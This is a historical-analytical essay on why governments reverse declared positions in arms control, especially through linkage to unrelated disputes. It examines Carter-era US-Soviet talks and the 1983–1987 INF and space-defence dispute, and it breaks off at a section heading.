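# Why states reverse declared positions in arms negotiations, and what that predicts for AI treaties

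## What counts as a reversal, and what linkage means

In arms control, a declared position is a government's public statement of what it will accept, propose or do, whether or not a treaty binds it to that position. Governments sometimes abandon a declared position because of a dispute over something else. In November 2023, Chinese and American officials met in Washington to discuss arms control and non-proliferation. On 17 July 2024, Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that China would hold off on discussing another round. He attributed the decision to continued American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and made no complaint about nuclear weapons (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

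A government reverses itself when it abandons its declared position, whether it moves towards an agreement or away from one. A president who drops a precondition and signs has therefore made a reversal. In a linkage reversal, the main cause is something other than the weapon. In a weapon-driven reversal, the cause is the weapon's military value, the balance of forces, cheating, or trouble with verification (checking that the other parties comply). Better inspections may calm a fear of cheating, but they do not resolve a dispute over Taiwan. The states that would have to agree limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, also quarrel over trade, territory and wars.

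### The stages of a commitment

A declared position is not legally binding, and a minister can drop it at a press conference, though doing so may cause serious political damage. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil. Germany and Japan enacted their side of the bargain more than six months before he acted on his, and the accord contained nothing to protect them if he backed out, but he kept his word. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have caused.

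A state's legal duties toward a treaty begin when it signs. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the British printing of a 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, sets out the rules. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet express consent to be bound. Until it ratifies, the signatory's only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party. A state reverses its position at this stage by announcing that it will not join, or by leaving the treaty unratified without announcing a decision.

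Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes the period between signature and ratification as time for states to seek approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs. A president who wants the treaty may fail to win that approval, and one who no longer wants it may decline to submit it.

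A treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force. This happens as provided in the treaty or, if the parties set no rule, once every negotiating state has consented, so by default a single hesitant state keeps the treaty from binding any of them. From then on, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not complying. A state can decline to ratify because its parliament is hostile to the treaty, but that hostility does not excuse noncompliance once the treaty is in force.

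A party that changes its mind after that has two lawful alternatives to breaking its word. Suspension means stopping some or all treaty duties without leaving the treaty, and is easier to undo than withdrawal. Withdrawal ends the commitment, normally under a withdrawal clause, which sets out when and with how much notice a state may leave.

A treaty that expires on its agreed date counts as a reversal only if a government had promised to renew or replace it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and President Donald Trump made no attempt to negotiate a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

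### Linkage and its forms

Linkage means making conduct on one issue depend on what happens on another. President Richard Nixon made it a method. Soon after his inauguration in 1969, he wrote to his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Soviets should not expect the benefits of cooperation in one area while they exploited tension in another. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I* quotes the letter. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, described a gentler version to senators, in which progress on one issue would add momentum to the rest.

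One form of linkage offers a reward on one issue for a concession on another. In October 1969 Nixon and Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that if Moscow helped bring about an acceptable peace in Vietnam, the United States might do something dramatic for US-Soviet relations. In a larger trade at the Bonn summit, Germany agreed to extra public stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, and Carter promised action on oil in return.

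Linkage can also mean a penalty on one issue for conduct on another. When North Vietnam launched an offensive with Soviet weapons in March 1972, Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to call off the Moscow summit, where the two powers were due to conclude their first agreements on strategic arms, unless the Kremlin restrained its ally. Rewards and penalties can be hard to tell apart. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes how Nixon won limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States still occupied. Whether Japan received a reward or escaped a penalty depends on whether one thinks it was owed the island anyway. Musgrave also found that Nixon refused to make the same link with Taiwan, although Taiwanese textiles posed a similar threat and Washington had similar leverage. A dispute therefore leads to linkage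 only if someone chooses to link the issues.

Soviet leaders hosted Nixon at the 1972 Moscow summit even though he had bombed North Vietnam and mined its harbours three weeks earlier. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger explains that they needed the summit to balance Nixon's visit to Beijing and were waiting for the West German parliament to ratify treaties they wanted. On his account, these two interests outweighed the dispute over Vietnam, so the summit was not the case of compartmentalisation it appears to be. Compartmentalisation, which Nixon's own State Department preferred to linkage, means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens on others.

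Those German treaties are also an example of domestic linkage, in which a legislature makes the connection. Chancellor Willy Brandt had negotiated them with the Soviet Union and Poland, but the parliament in Bonn would not ratify them without an agreement on access to Berlin, and that agreement depended on Washington. Meanwhile, Moscow was refusing to agree to a summit until it got progress on Berlin, a tactic Kissinger calls reverse-linkage. He thinks this was a major miscalculation, because the Soviets themselves needed a Berlin agreement to get the treaties ratified.

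### Putnam's two-level game

Work on how domestic politics affects international negotiations usually starts from Putnam's account. He pictured a national leader who sits at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, ministries, interest groups and his own political advisers. A move that is sensible at one table can be ruinous at the other. Putnam calls the bargaining between negotiators Level I and the decision at home on whether to accept the result Level II. He uses "ratification" for any such decision, formal or informal, including a Senate vote or a trade union's refusal to go along with an austerity programme. He does not confine the idea to democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

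The central term is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would gain enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because an amendment reopens the bargaining abroad. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose that two countries, Arden and Belmar, have 500 missiles each, and both presidents want a treaty that caps each side at 300. Belmar's parliament will approve it. Arden's has 100 members, and the constitution requires 67 votes for a treaty. Sixty members think the cap makes Arden safer. Twenty oppose any treaty with Belmar. The other twenty represent the coast. They don't object to the cap, but Belmar has closed its waters to Arden's fishing fleet, and they won't vote for anything Belmar wants until it reopens them. The treaty gets 60 votes and fails, though nobody in either country has changed their mind about missiles.

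The same 60 votes would have been enough under a simple majority. Putnam argues that the US Senate's two-thirds requirement for treaties shrinks the American win-set, which helps American negotiators drive a hard bargain but makes other governments warier of dealing with them. Belmar's president can also get the treaty passed by reopening the fishing grounds, which would bring the vote to 80. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, in which a deal abroad makes possible something at home that domestic politics alone could not have delivered.

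Musgrave works out when such packages succeed. In his model a president proposes a policy, and a legislature and a foreign government can each refuse it. Policy on each issue runs from 0, the foreign government's ideal, to 1, the legislature's, with the president's ideal at 0.5. The status quo is 0.75 on one issue, where the legislature vetoes any move down, and 0.25 on the other, where the foreign government vetoes any move up, so neither issue can move alone. If the president offers 0.5 on both together, the legislature and the foreign government each end up about 0.71 from their ideal points, measured in a straight line across the two issues, compared with 0.79 under the status quo, and both accept. Linkage can produce an agreement that talks confined to the weapon would never reach, so reversals towards a treaty need the same scrutiny as walkouts.

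Arms treaties are also hard to ratify at home (Level II) because people there mostly want the same thing, deeper cuts on the other side, but disagree about how much it would hurt to have no deal. Putnam argues that this kind of division tends to wreck agreements, whereas division can make agreement easier when people at home want different things, as they did over oil prices and public spending in 1978.

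### Why stated reasons need checking

Arden's president made a promise he could not keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to voluntary defection, where a government could keep its word but chooses not to. Belmar may be unable to tell the two apart, and a leader who no longer wants a treaty has an incentive to blame his parliament. Even a leader who means to sign gains by exaggerating his troubles at home, because the other side will then ask less of him.

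Governments also choose reasons that put the blame elsewhere. Lin said Washington was entirely responsible. VOA quoted the State Department's spokesman as replying that China was following Russia's lead in refusing arms control while other disputes were open. China also had an older reason for staying away that did concern the weapons. Its traditional position, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), was that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts.

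Sometimes a state has no single reason for its position. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes such a case on the American side of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Secretary of State William Rogers wanted strict limits because he thought missile defences were destabilising. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought they were an American strength and wanted as many as he could get. But in August 1969 the Senate funded the first phase of deployment only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and Laird concluded that if Congress would not pay for more, a treaty should hold the Soviets to the same low level. The two departments therefore backed one proposal for nearly opposite reasons. When it later seemed that Congress might pay for four sites, the Defense Department began to demand four American sites for every Soviet one, although Moscow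 had already accepted low limits in principle. The treaty allowed each side two sites.

Private papers help, but they have to be read with care. Kissinger admits that he and Dobrynin at times presented arguments "to serve the moment", and that Dobrynin gave assurances that the Soviets wanted to calm Indochina while Soviet weapons were flowing there. He also repeats a remark by Dean Acheson, an earlier secretary of state, that nobody ever came out second best in his own memorandum of conversation. Kissinger's and Dobrynin's records of the same meetings do not always match, and Dobrynin's mention China less often.

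### Four questions for every case

1. Had the weapon's value, the balance of forces or the ability to verify changed? If so, the outside quarrel may be a pretext, or one cause among several. Such changes are often slow, so the place to look is the preceding years and not the preceding week. China's stock of warheads, about 620 according to Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, has been growing faster than the American or the Russian one, and a state in the middle of a build-up has its own reasons to avoid limits.

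2. Did the reversal follow an outside event closely? This is the weakest evidence of the four, because rivals quarrel so often that some event nearly always comes first. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four American approvals of arms packages for Taiwan between December 2023 and June 2024, just before China's refusal. He also reports an offer of military financing to Taiwan in August 2023, three months before China came to the talks. Timing counts for more when the event was new in kind or size, and when similar events had passed without a reversal.

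3. Do internal documents give the same reason as the public statement? Where archives are open, this is the best evidence, particularly papers that more than one ministry wrote before the decision. Memoirs are worth less. For most reversals of the past twenty years the papers are still closed, and their absence should count neither for linkage nor against it.

4. Did the position return when the outside quarrel eased? A government that comes back with the military balance unchanged probably had little objection to the limits themselves. The difficulty is that several things tend to ease at once. In the autumn of 1971 Moscow agreed to the summit that it had been delaying. By then the powers had settled access to Berlin, and Washington had also revealed Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing, so the Soviet return fits either explanation.

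A case that passes on all four counts, with no change in the weapon, is almost certainly a linkage reversal. If both the weapon and the quarrel changed, the fourth question usually deserves the most weight, because a government can give a false excuse without immediate consequences, but returning to the table means accepting talks about the weapon itself. If the quarrel is still going on, the case is best labelled "unresolved", whatever the spokesmen have said.

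## The United States drops three arms negotiations with Moscow, 1977 to 1986

Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 wanting to negotiate with the Soviet Union over almost every kind of weapon. In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, went to Moscow with a proposal for deep cuts in long-range nuclear arms. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, rejected it outright, but the two governments agreed to set up working groups on nine arms control subjects (Langvandslien, *Promising Restraint*, 2004). One group covered naval forces in the Indian Ocean and another the sale of conventional weapons to poorer countries. Before Carter left office, Washington had abandoned both sets of talks. It had also shelved the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II), on long-range nuclear forces, which Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June 1979.

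In all three cases the United States reversed its position, and the reason seemed to be a dispute over another issue. The State Department's Office of the Historian has since published many of the internal papers, so readers can often check whether officials gave each other the same reason they gave Moscow.

### The Indian Ocean talks

On 9 March 1977 Carter said he favoured completely demilitarising the Indian Ocean. Nikolai Podgorny, the Soviet head of state, soon answered that his country would like to make it a "zone of peace". Negotiators then settled on a more modest aim they called stabilisation, under which each side would keep its forces there at roughly their existing level. Paul Warnke, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), led the American team, and the diplomat Lev Mendelevich led the Soviet one. The two teams held four rounds of talks between June 1977 and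 February 1978.

In July 1977 Somalia, on the ocean's north-western shore, invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia. Moscow had armed Somalia for years but switched sides, and in November it began flying weapons and Cuban troops to Ethiopia. Langvandslien estimates that Moscow sent about $1 billion of equipment over the next three months.

On 24 January 1978 the Special Coordination Committee, a White House group of senior officials, met to prepare for the fourth round, due to open in Bern on 7 February. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported to him that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had argued strongly for a postponement (Brzezinski 1978, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*). The majority preferred a shortened round in which Warnke would deliver a "stiff message" about Soviet activities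 in the Horn of Africa, and Brzezinski agreed.

The war was already affecting the bargaining, as a small dispute over submarines shows. In the previous round the Americans had proposed banning all submarine support facilities from the ocean. The Soviets objected that they had kept a submarine tender (a supply and repair ship) there in the past. The committee accepted that the American demand did not fit the idea of stabilisation, and Warnke asked for permission to drop it. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs wanted to hold the concession back until they could trade it for something. Brzezinski advised Carter against conceding because the delegation was taking a tough line in this round, and Carter agreed.

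The Bern round achieved little. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Vance that Mendelevich was disappointed and that Warnke had been unwilling even to set a date for the next meeting, according to an American record published by the National Security Archive (1978), a research institute in Washington. The delegations never met for a fifth round.

In the summer of 1979 Moscow asked about resuming the talks, and officials met at the White House to settle a reply. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1979), on which Carter wrote "ok", lists the points they agreed on. The American delegate would tell Mendelevich that the talks had made some progress but that turmoil in the region had held them up. Some of the turmoil had to do with the level of Soviet deployments during the fighting in the Horn. Events in Iran and Afghanistan were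 not necessarily Moscow's direct responsibility, but they had also changed the situation. Caution was needed because Carter and Brezhnev had failed to narrow their differences over regional conflicts at their Vienna summit that June. The United States remained committed to the talks, and the heads of delegation could meet in the autumn to see whether conditions had improved.

The Soviet deployments are the best argument for calling this a weapon-driven reversal. The talks concerned how many ships and aircraft each side could keep in the region, and a government that sends in more while it is negotiating a freeze gives the other side reason to doubt the freeze. But a bigger Soviet squadron also made a cap more useful to Washington, as long as the cap held the Soviets to their earlier level. The American team was already pressing Moscow for the most restrictive description it could get of past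 Soviet aircraft deployments. The military questions also did not look intractable in January 1978, since the committee unanimously accepted nine further recommendations, all technical. The committee's message for Moscow was about Soviet activities in the Horn. Linkage therefore explains the break itself better.

That explanation works less well for the refusal to resume. Somalia pulled its army out of the Ogaden in March 1978, which eased the original quarrel, but the Americans did not return to the talks. By then they had more use for their ships. In January 1978 the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon had already objected to wording that would limit their future flexibility (part of that passage is still secret). A year later a revolution drove out the Shah of Iran, Washington's closest ally on the Persian Gulf. In January 1980 Carter declared that the United States would defend the Gulf by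 force if necessary, which left the navy with little interest in a ceiling. The war in the Horn probably interrupted the talks, and the growing military value of an American fleet in the region then kept them from restarting. Moscow could have done little to revive them, because even American officials did not hold it directly responsible for everything they were complaining about.

### The dispute between Vance and Brzezinski

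The war in the Horn also set off a debate within the administration over whether to tie progress on SALT to a Soviet withdrawal. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the Horn summarizes the two positions. Vance thought that an agreement limiting strategic arms mattered far more than American frustration at the Soviet military presence in Africa. Brzezinski thought that if the Soviet Union got away with its intervention in Ethiopia, it would be bolder in the continent's other conflicts.

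This reflected a disagreement over how much an arms treaty benefits each country. Withholding a treaty punishes Moscow only if Moscow wants it more than Washington does. If the limits protect both countries about equally, the United States loses about as much as the Soviet Union by withholding the treaty. Brzezinski could reply that a treaty needs public confidence to survive, and that Soviet interventions were eroding that confidence.

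Dropping arms talks was only one possible way to penalise Moscow. On 22 February 1978, days after the Bern round, the Special Coordination Committee discussed what to do if Ethiopian or Cuban troops crossed into Somalia. Brzezinski wanted to send an aircraft carrier and its escorts, but Vance and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, opposed him. Brzezinski also raised closer ties with China as a way to increase the penalty for the Soviets, and Brown answered that this "would certainly get their attention". The National Security Archive's annotated list of documents, *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*, describes the exchange. Ten months later the opening to China helped to wreck a different negotiation.

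Carter tried to satisfy both men. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the instructions he gave Vance in April 1978 for a trip to Moscow. Vance was to say that détente, the relaxation of tension between the two powers, "cannot be compartmentalized", and that the United States would negotiate SALT "on its own terms", though not in isolation from the rest of the relationship. If Soviet conduct did not improve, Carter wrote, SALT would suffer from the resulting "deterioration in the political environment". This is closer to a forecast than a threat, because Carter did not say that he would hold the treaty back. Putnam's account of domestic ratification helps explain how worsening relations could turn politics at home against the treaty.

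Soviet leaders put the American warnings down to electioneering, and the warnings gave them little reason to change course in Ethiopia. On 8 June 1978, the day after Carter gave a speech on Soviet relations at the US Naval Academy, Brezhnev told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that Carter seemed intent on winning re-election under an anti-Soviet banner. Brezhnev proposed to fight for détente and rebut Western charges about Soviet policy in Africa.

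Neither adviser won the argument in 1978. Vance and Carter raised the war in the Horn of Africa with Soviet officials several times, which in the official historian's judgement made relations worse, but the SALT negotiators kept working. The same war had stopped the naval talks in February. Washington applied linkage to those talks but not to SALT, the negotiation it cared about most.

### The arms transfer talks

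On 19 May 1977 Carter announced that the United States would cut its arms sales and use them as a foreign policy tool only in exceptional cases. He said the United States should move first because it was the world's largest arms exporter, but that lasting reductions would need the cooperation of other suppliers. The Soviet Union was the obvious partner because the two powers together accounted for more than two-thirds of arms sales to the Third World.

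Vance had already proposed the idea to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in Moscow that March. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Kremlin, Gromyko said he would look at any concrete proposal, and the more specific the better. He also asked who had forced the United States to supply Iran with billions of dollars' worth of weapons, so Washington knew from this first conversation that Iran would come up. When Vance suggested looking at the Middle East, Gromyko said he would favour doing so as part of a peace settlement there, and that arms sales and wars could be separated only on paper.

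The first round, in Washington in December 1977, was exploratory. Leslie Gelb of the State Department led the American side. He later said that the administration put him in charge instead of ACDA because it regarded the talks as essentially a foreign policy negotiation. Before the second round, in Helsinki in May 1978, American officials disagreed about what to propose. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* for that April describes the two approaches. The State Department wanted to name regions for restraint, including the Horn, southern Africa and Latin America. ACDA preferred general rules for suppliers, such as a promise not to be the first to bring a more powerful type of weapon into a region, or a ban on transferring shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Brzezinski's National Security Council staff sided with ACDA and added that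 any list of regions should include some that were awkward for the United States, such as the Middle East.

In *Presidential Directive/NSC–36*, Brzezinski passed on Carter's decision to press both kinds of proposal. The main purpose of the Helsinki round was to find out whether the Soviets were serious. The Soviets returned in July, when the Americans proposed restraint in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The delegations agreed on a three-part framework of legal criteria for who could buy arms, technical limits by type and quantity, and a choice of regions in which to apply them. Gelb reported "good progress".

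Before the fourth round, in Mexico City in December, the Soviets signaled that they would name regions of their own, East Asia and West Asia. Washington understood this to mean that Iran, South Korea and China would all come up for discussion. Carter was in the final stage of secret negotiations to open full diplomatic relations with Beijing, which included discussion of possible American arms sales to China. In Iran, the Shah was losing his hold on power. Nicholas Platt, an Asia specialist on Brzezinski's staff, had warned in October that if word got out that Washington was discussing weapons in East Asia with Moscow, nothing would do more to undercut its relations with allies there and with "important non-allies like the Chinese". He called such talks "an invitation to mischief".

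Langvandslien traces the delegation's orders to a meeting of the Special Coordination Committee before the round. Brzezinski argued there that the Americans should tell the Soviets that these regions were not up for discussion, and should walk out if the Soviets raised them anyway. Gelb, standing in for Vance, expected nothing to come of the Soviet proposal but thought it unheard of to refuse even to listen. Carter sided with Brzezinski and gave the delegation the order to walk out. During the round Brzezinski threatened to recall Gelb unless he "developed rapidly the necessary enthusiasm for the President's position". Gelb resigned the following April.

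In December, Brzezinski rejected a position close to the one his own staff had taken in April, when they wanted the list of regions to include some that would be uncomfortable for Washington. Over those eight months, the Shah's situation and the value of good relations with Beijing had changed, but nothing about the weapons had.

Brown (1979), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to the President’s Assistant*, defended the instructions for Mexico City as tactically necessary. He wrote that they had made it clear the United States would not discuss Soviet-proposed regions merely to get Moscow to discuss Africa. Brown still wanted regional limits and thought Africa was the best candidate. He suggested letting each side nominate regions, with neither making proposals until both had agreed that a region was suitable. That would have let Washington block proposals on China and Iran without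 having to walk out.

The Mexico City round ended on 15 December 1978, the day Carter announced that the United States and China would establish diplomatic relations. The joint statement promised only another meeting in Helsinki, with no date set. The State Department's spokesman gave no reason for the lack of results, according to *Arms-limit talks sag* (1978) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. American officials privately confirmed that Washington had changed its position on regions just before the talks. They said Brzezinski had feared pressure to cut arms sales to the Persian Gulf and South Korea.

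Gromyko raised the matter with Carter in Vienna in June 1979, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records their exchange. Gromyko said the Americans had proposed the regions that interested them, refused to discuss any others, and then "simply walked out of the talks". Carter replied that it was better not to begin with areas where either country had long-standing commitments, such as South Korea and Japan for the United States, and Vietnam and Ethiopia for the Soviet Union.

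Neither version quite fits the facts. The American delegation stayed for ten days rather than leaving early, worked on the legal and technical criteria, and agreed to a joint statement. But Carter's principle would also have ruled out his own side's proposal, because sub-Saharan Africa includes Ethiopia, where the Soviet Union had just helped win a war. Brown thought Africa was promising partly because Moscow had shown it was willing to send large amounts of military aid there.

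The two leaders agreed in Vienna that their representatives would meet promptly to discuss another round, and the heads of delegation were due to meet on 25 September. On 21 September the State Department postponed the meeting, saying in a telegram that it would be inappropriate to hold it "while Cuban question is unresolved", a reference to the recent discovery of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Soviet Government* (1979) reproduces a Soviet note of 12 October and quotes the telegram in a footnote. In the note, the Soviets complained that the Americans had "sharply changed course" and had cancelled the September meeting without explanation.

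This second break is the clearest case of linkage in the Carter papers. Within days of the decision, officials wrote down the reason for it, which had nothing to do with arms sales. The break was a badly designed penalty because the Soviets, if their complaint was honest, had to guess what they were being penalized for.

The first break, in Mexico City, is harder to classify because the talks concerned relations between suppliers and their customers, and arms sales to Iran were partly a tool of diplomacy. Still, American officials objected that merely discussing limits would damage their standing with third countries, not that limits would upset the military balance or that they could not check Soviet compliance. That makes the break a linkage reversal, though an unusual one, because the outside interest was a new partner and an ally in trouble, and the United States aimed to protect them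 more than to punish Moscow.

Barry Blechman, who represented ACDA in the talks, blamed the failure instead on bureaucratic confusion, personal rivalries and tactical errors. *Limiting Arms Sales to Third World*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times article, attributed it to the general decline in relations between the superpowers. Langvandslien attributes the failure mainly to that decline and its timing to the administration's handling of the talks. The decline does not explain why only Washington lost interest. Moscow proposed in March 1979 to resume the talks, Gromyko said in June that he was ready, and Moscow asked in the October note what Washington wanted to do next.

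In March 1980 Vance announced the end of Carter's ceiling on American arms sales, citing the lack of "agreed international restraint". The lack was real, but Washington now also wanted to arm friendly governments around the Gulf. West European governments had made their own cooperation depend on Soviet cuts, probably expecting that these would never come, and French sales to the Third World rose from $1.3 billion in 1977 to $2.7 billion in 1981.

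### SALT II: signed, shelved and mostly observed

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 launchers for long-range nuclear weapons, counting land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. This limit was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The treaty also set lower limits on missiles that carried several warheads, and it was to last until the end of 1985.

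At the first full session in Vienna, Brezhnev asked what would become of SALT if one side, "for reasons of its own", later began to revise its decisions. The National Security Archive takes this as a reference to March 1977, when Vance's proposal for deep cuts set aside a framework that Brezhnev had agreed with President Gerald Ford. Later US reversals also justified his question.

SALT II needed 67 votes in the Senate. At the end of August 1979 Frank Church, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, disclosed the presence of the Soviet brigade in Cuba and said that the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade stayed. It then emerged that Soviet troops had been in Cuba since the early 1960s. On 1 October Carter told the country that the brigade was no reason to abandon the treaty. Ten days earlier his State Department had cancelled the arms transfer meeting over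 the same brigade, so Carter had again spared the negotiation he valued most.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter wrote to Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, asking him to delay the debate on the treaty. He gave the invasion as his reason, and added that he still believed the treaty was in the national security interest of the United States.

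The Senate might well have rejected the treaty even if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan, so the invasion may have spared Carter a defeat. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the full Senate by nine votes to six, a smaller majority than the two-thirds it would need there. On 20 December, a week before the invasion, the Armed Services Committee adopted a report against it by ten votes to none, with seven members abstaining. Much of the criticism was about the weapons, since the treaty let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large missiles of a kind that the United States did not have. The United States had also lost the listening posts in Iran that it used to monitor Soviet missile tests after the revolution there, which made compliance harder to check. But other senators wanted a larger defence budget in return for their votes, and Carter could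 offer them that.

The Senate never voted on the treaty, so nobody can know whether it would have passed. The invasion of Afghanistan was probably not just an excuse for stopping the debate. Carter was still campaigning for the treaty in December, and he accepted losses in other areas to respond to the invasion, including a grain embargo that hurt American farmers in an election year. The decision to stop the debate in January 1980 was a linkage reversal. But the treaty failed to win approval for at least two reasons, one of which was doubt about its terms.

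The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also bears on the dispute between Vance and Brzezinski. On 4 December 1979, three weeks before the invasion, Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote to him that Moscow feared relations would keep worsening and put all cooperation in question, including arms control. Moscow also seemed to have concluded, he wrote, that the advantages of intervening more directly in Afghanistan now outweighed the "inevitable price" in American and regional reactions. If Shulman was right, SALT had lost much of its power to restrain Moscow, because a government that already expects to lose a treaty gives up little by provoking the other side.

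Vance could take this as proof that tying arms control to everything else had worn out the incentive. Brzezinski drew the opposite lesson, writing in his memoirs that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". He thought a firm response in the Horn in 1978 would have kept the Soviets out of later adventures and saved the treaty. We can't tell from the evidence who was right, because Washington never tried either policy consistently. It complained about Africa often enough to irritate Moscow but kept negotiating on SALT, which showed Moscow that it could ignore the complaints without endangering the talks. After the invasion Brzezinski's became the dominant voice, according to the Office of the Historian's *Structure and Scope of the Foreign Relations Series*.

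Carter's other arms control projects also faded after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but several were already in trouble for other reasons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on arms control, the Soviets would not accept on-site inspections in the talks on chemical weapons and a nuclear test ban, and they insisted on including the American space shuttle in the talks on anti-satellite weapons. Better relations would not have removed these obstacles, although they might have made each side more willing to look for a way around them.

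Ronald Reagan called SALT II fatally flawed when he ran against Carter in 1980, and as president he refused to seek ratification of the shelved treaty. In May 1982 he nevertheless announced that the United States would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both countries then kept within most of its ceilings on missiles with several warheads by retiring old submarines or missiles as new ones entered service. They did so through the worst years of the late Cold War, while the fighting in Afghanistan continued.

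Neither side ever fully observed the treaty. At signature the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and the United States 2,283. The Soviets would have had to scrap more than 250 to reach the final ceiling, but they did not because the treaty was not in force. Each side kept the limits that required little change and ignored the one that would have forced it to cut. Shelving the treaty also delayed the next stage. In a 1980 disarmament debate recorded by the United Nations, one delegate complained that the postponement stood in the way of SALT III, which was meant to bring significant reductions.

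Unlike ratification, informal observance needed no vote, so no senator could hold it up over Cuba or Afghanistan. Nor did either government have to praise the other in order to continue. This informality also made it easy to end. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that American decisions about strategic forces would no longer follow the SALT limits. The reasons he gave concerned weapons. He accused the Soviet Union of deploying a type of missile that the treaty forbade, and of encoding the radio signals from its missile tests so that American analysts could not read them. In November the Air Force fitted cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber, which took the United States over one of the ceilings.

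## The Soviet Union ties missile cuts to space defences, then unties them, 1983 to 1987

While Washington and Moscow were informally observing SALT II, they were also arguing about shorter-range missiles, which the treaty had largely left out. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could fly 5,000 km, far enough to hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO replied in December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. The United States would station 572 missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles) and would meanwhile negotiate limits with Moscow. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. In March 1983, when formal talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) were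 in their second year, Reagan announced a separate project, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to research ways to destroy Soviet long-range missiles in flight, including from space. Soviet leaders concluded that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and then stop whatever the Soviet Union fired back.

### The walkout and the return

Moscow's offers varied between 1981 and 1983, but all of them would have let it keep a large force of SS-20s while NATO got no American missiles. It justified this by counting British and French missiles on the Western side. On 15 November 1983 Washington proposed that each side have 420 warheads worldwide, and Moscow refused. On 23 November, as the first American missiles reached Europe, the Soviet delegation left the talks. This chronology comes from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), which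 the agency wrote for the Senate while seeking approval of the finished treaty.

The walkout was a weapon-driven reversal. The Soviets left when the missiles arrived, as they had threatened to do. They also stopped the parallel negotiations on long-range weapons, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), as Woolf (2020) notes in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*. Those talks did not resume until 1985.

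In June 1984 Moscow proposed new talks, but only on weapons in space. Washington accepted at once and said it also wanted to discuss how to resume talks on missiles. Moscow then declined. By November the two governments had agreed to negotiate on both space weapons and missiles, and in January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz met Andrei Gromyko in Geneva to decide how to do so. According to the Office of the Historian, Reagan had instructed Shultz to keep the talks on intermediate-range and long-range missiles "substantively separate", to avoid a forum on space alone, and to protect SDI. Shultz and Gromyko nevertheless agreed in their joint statement that all the questions would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship".

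Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a veteran of the Nixon and Ford administrations, called this "mushy compromise language" in the Los Angeles Times (1985), and Shultz declined to explain it. The vagueness was useful because the Americans could point to three separate negotiating groups, while the Soviets could point to the sentence. Moscow had not decided how tight the link should be either. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig found that someone at a General Staff meeting in October 1984 suggested a compromise in which the two sides could agree on missile cuts first but carry them out only after they had also agreed on space. He drew on participants' memoirs and the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party Central Committee official who worked on the defence industry.

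### The link loosens, then tightens

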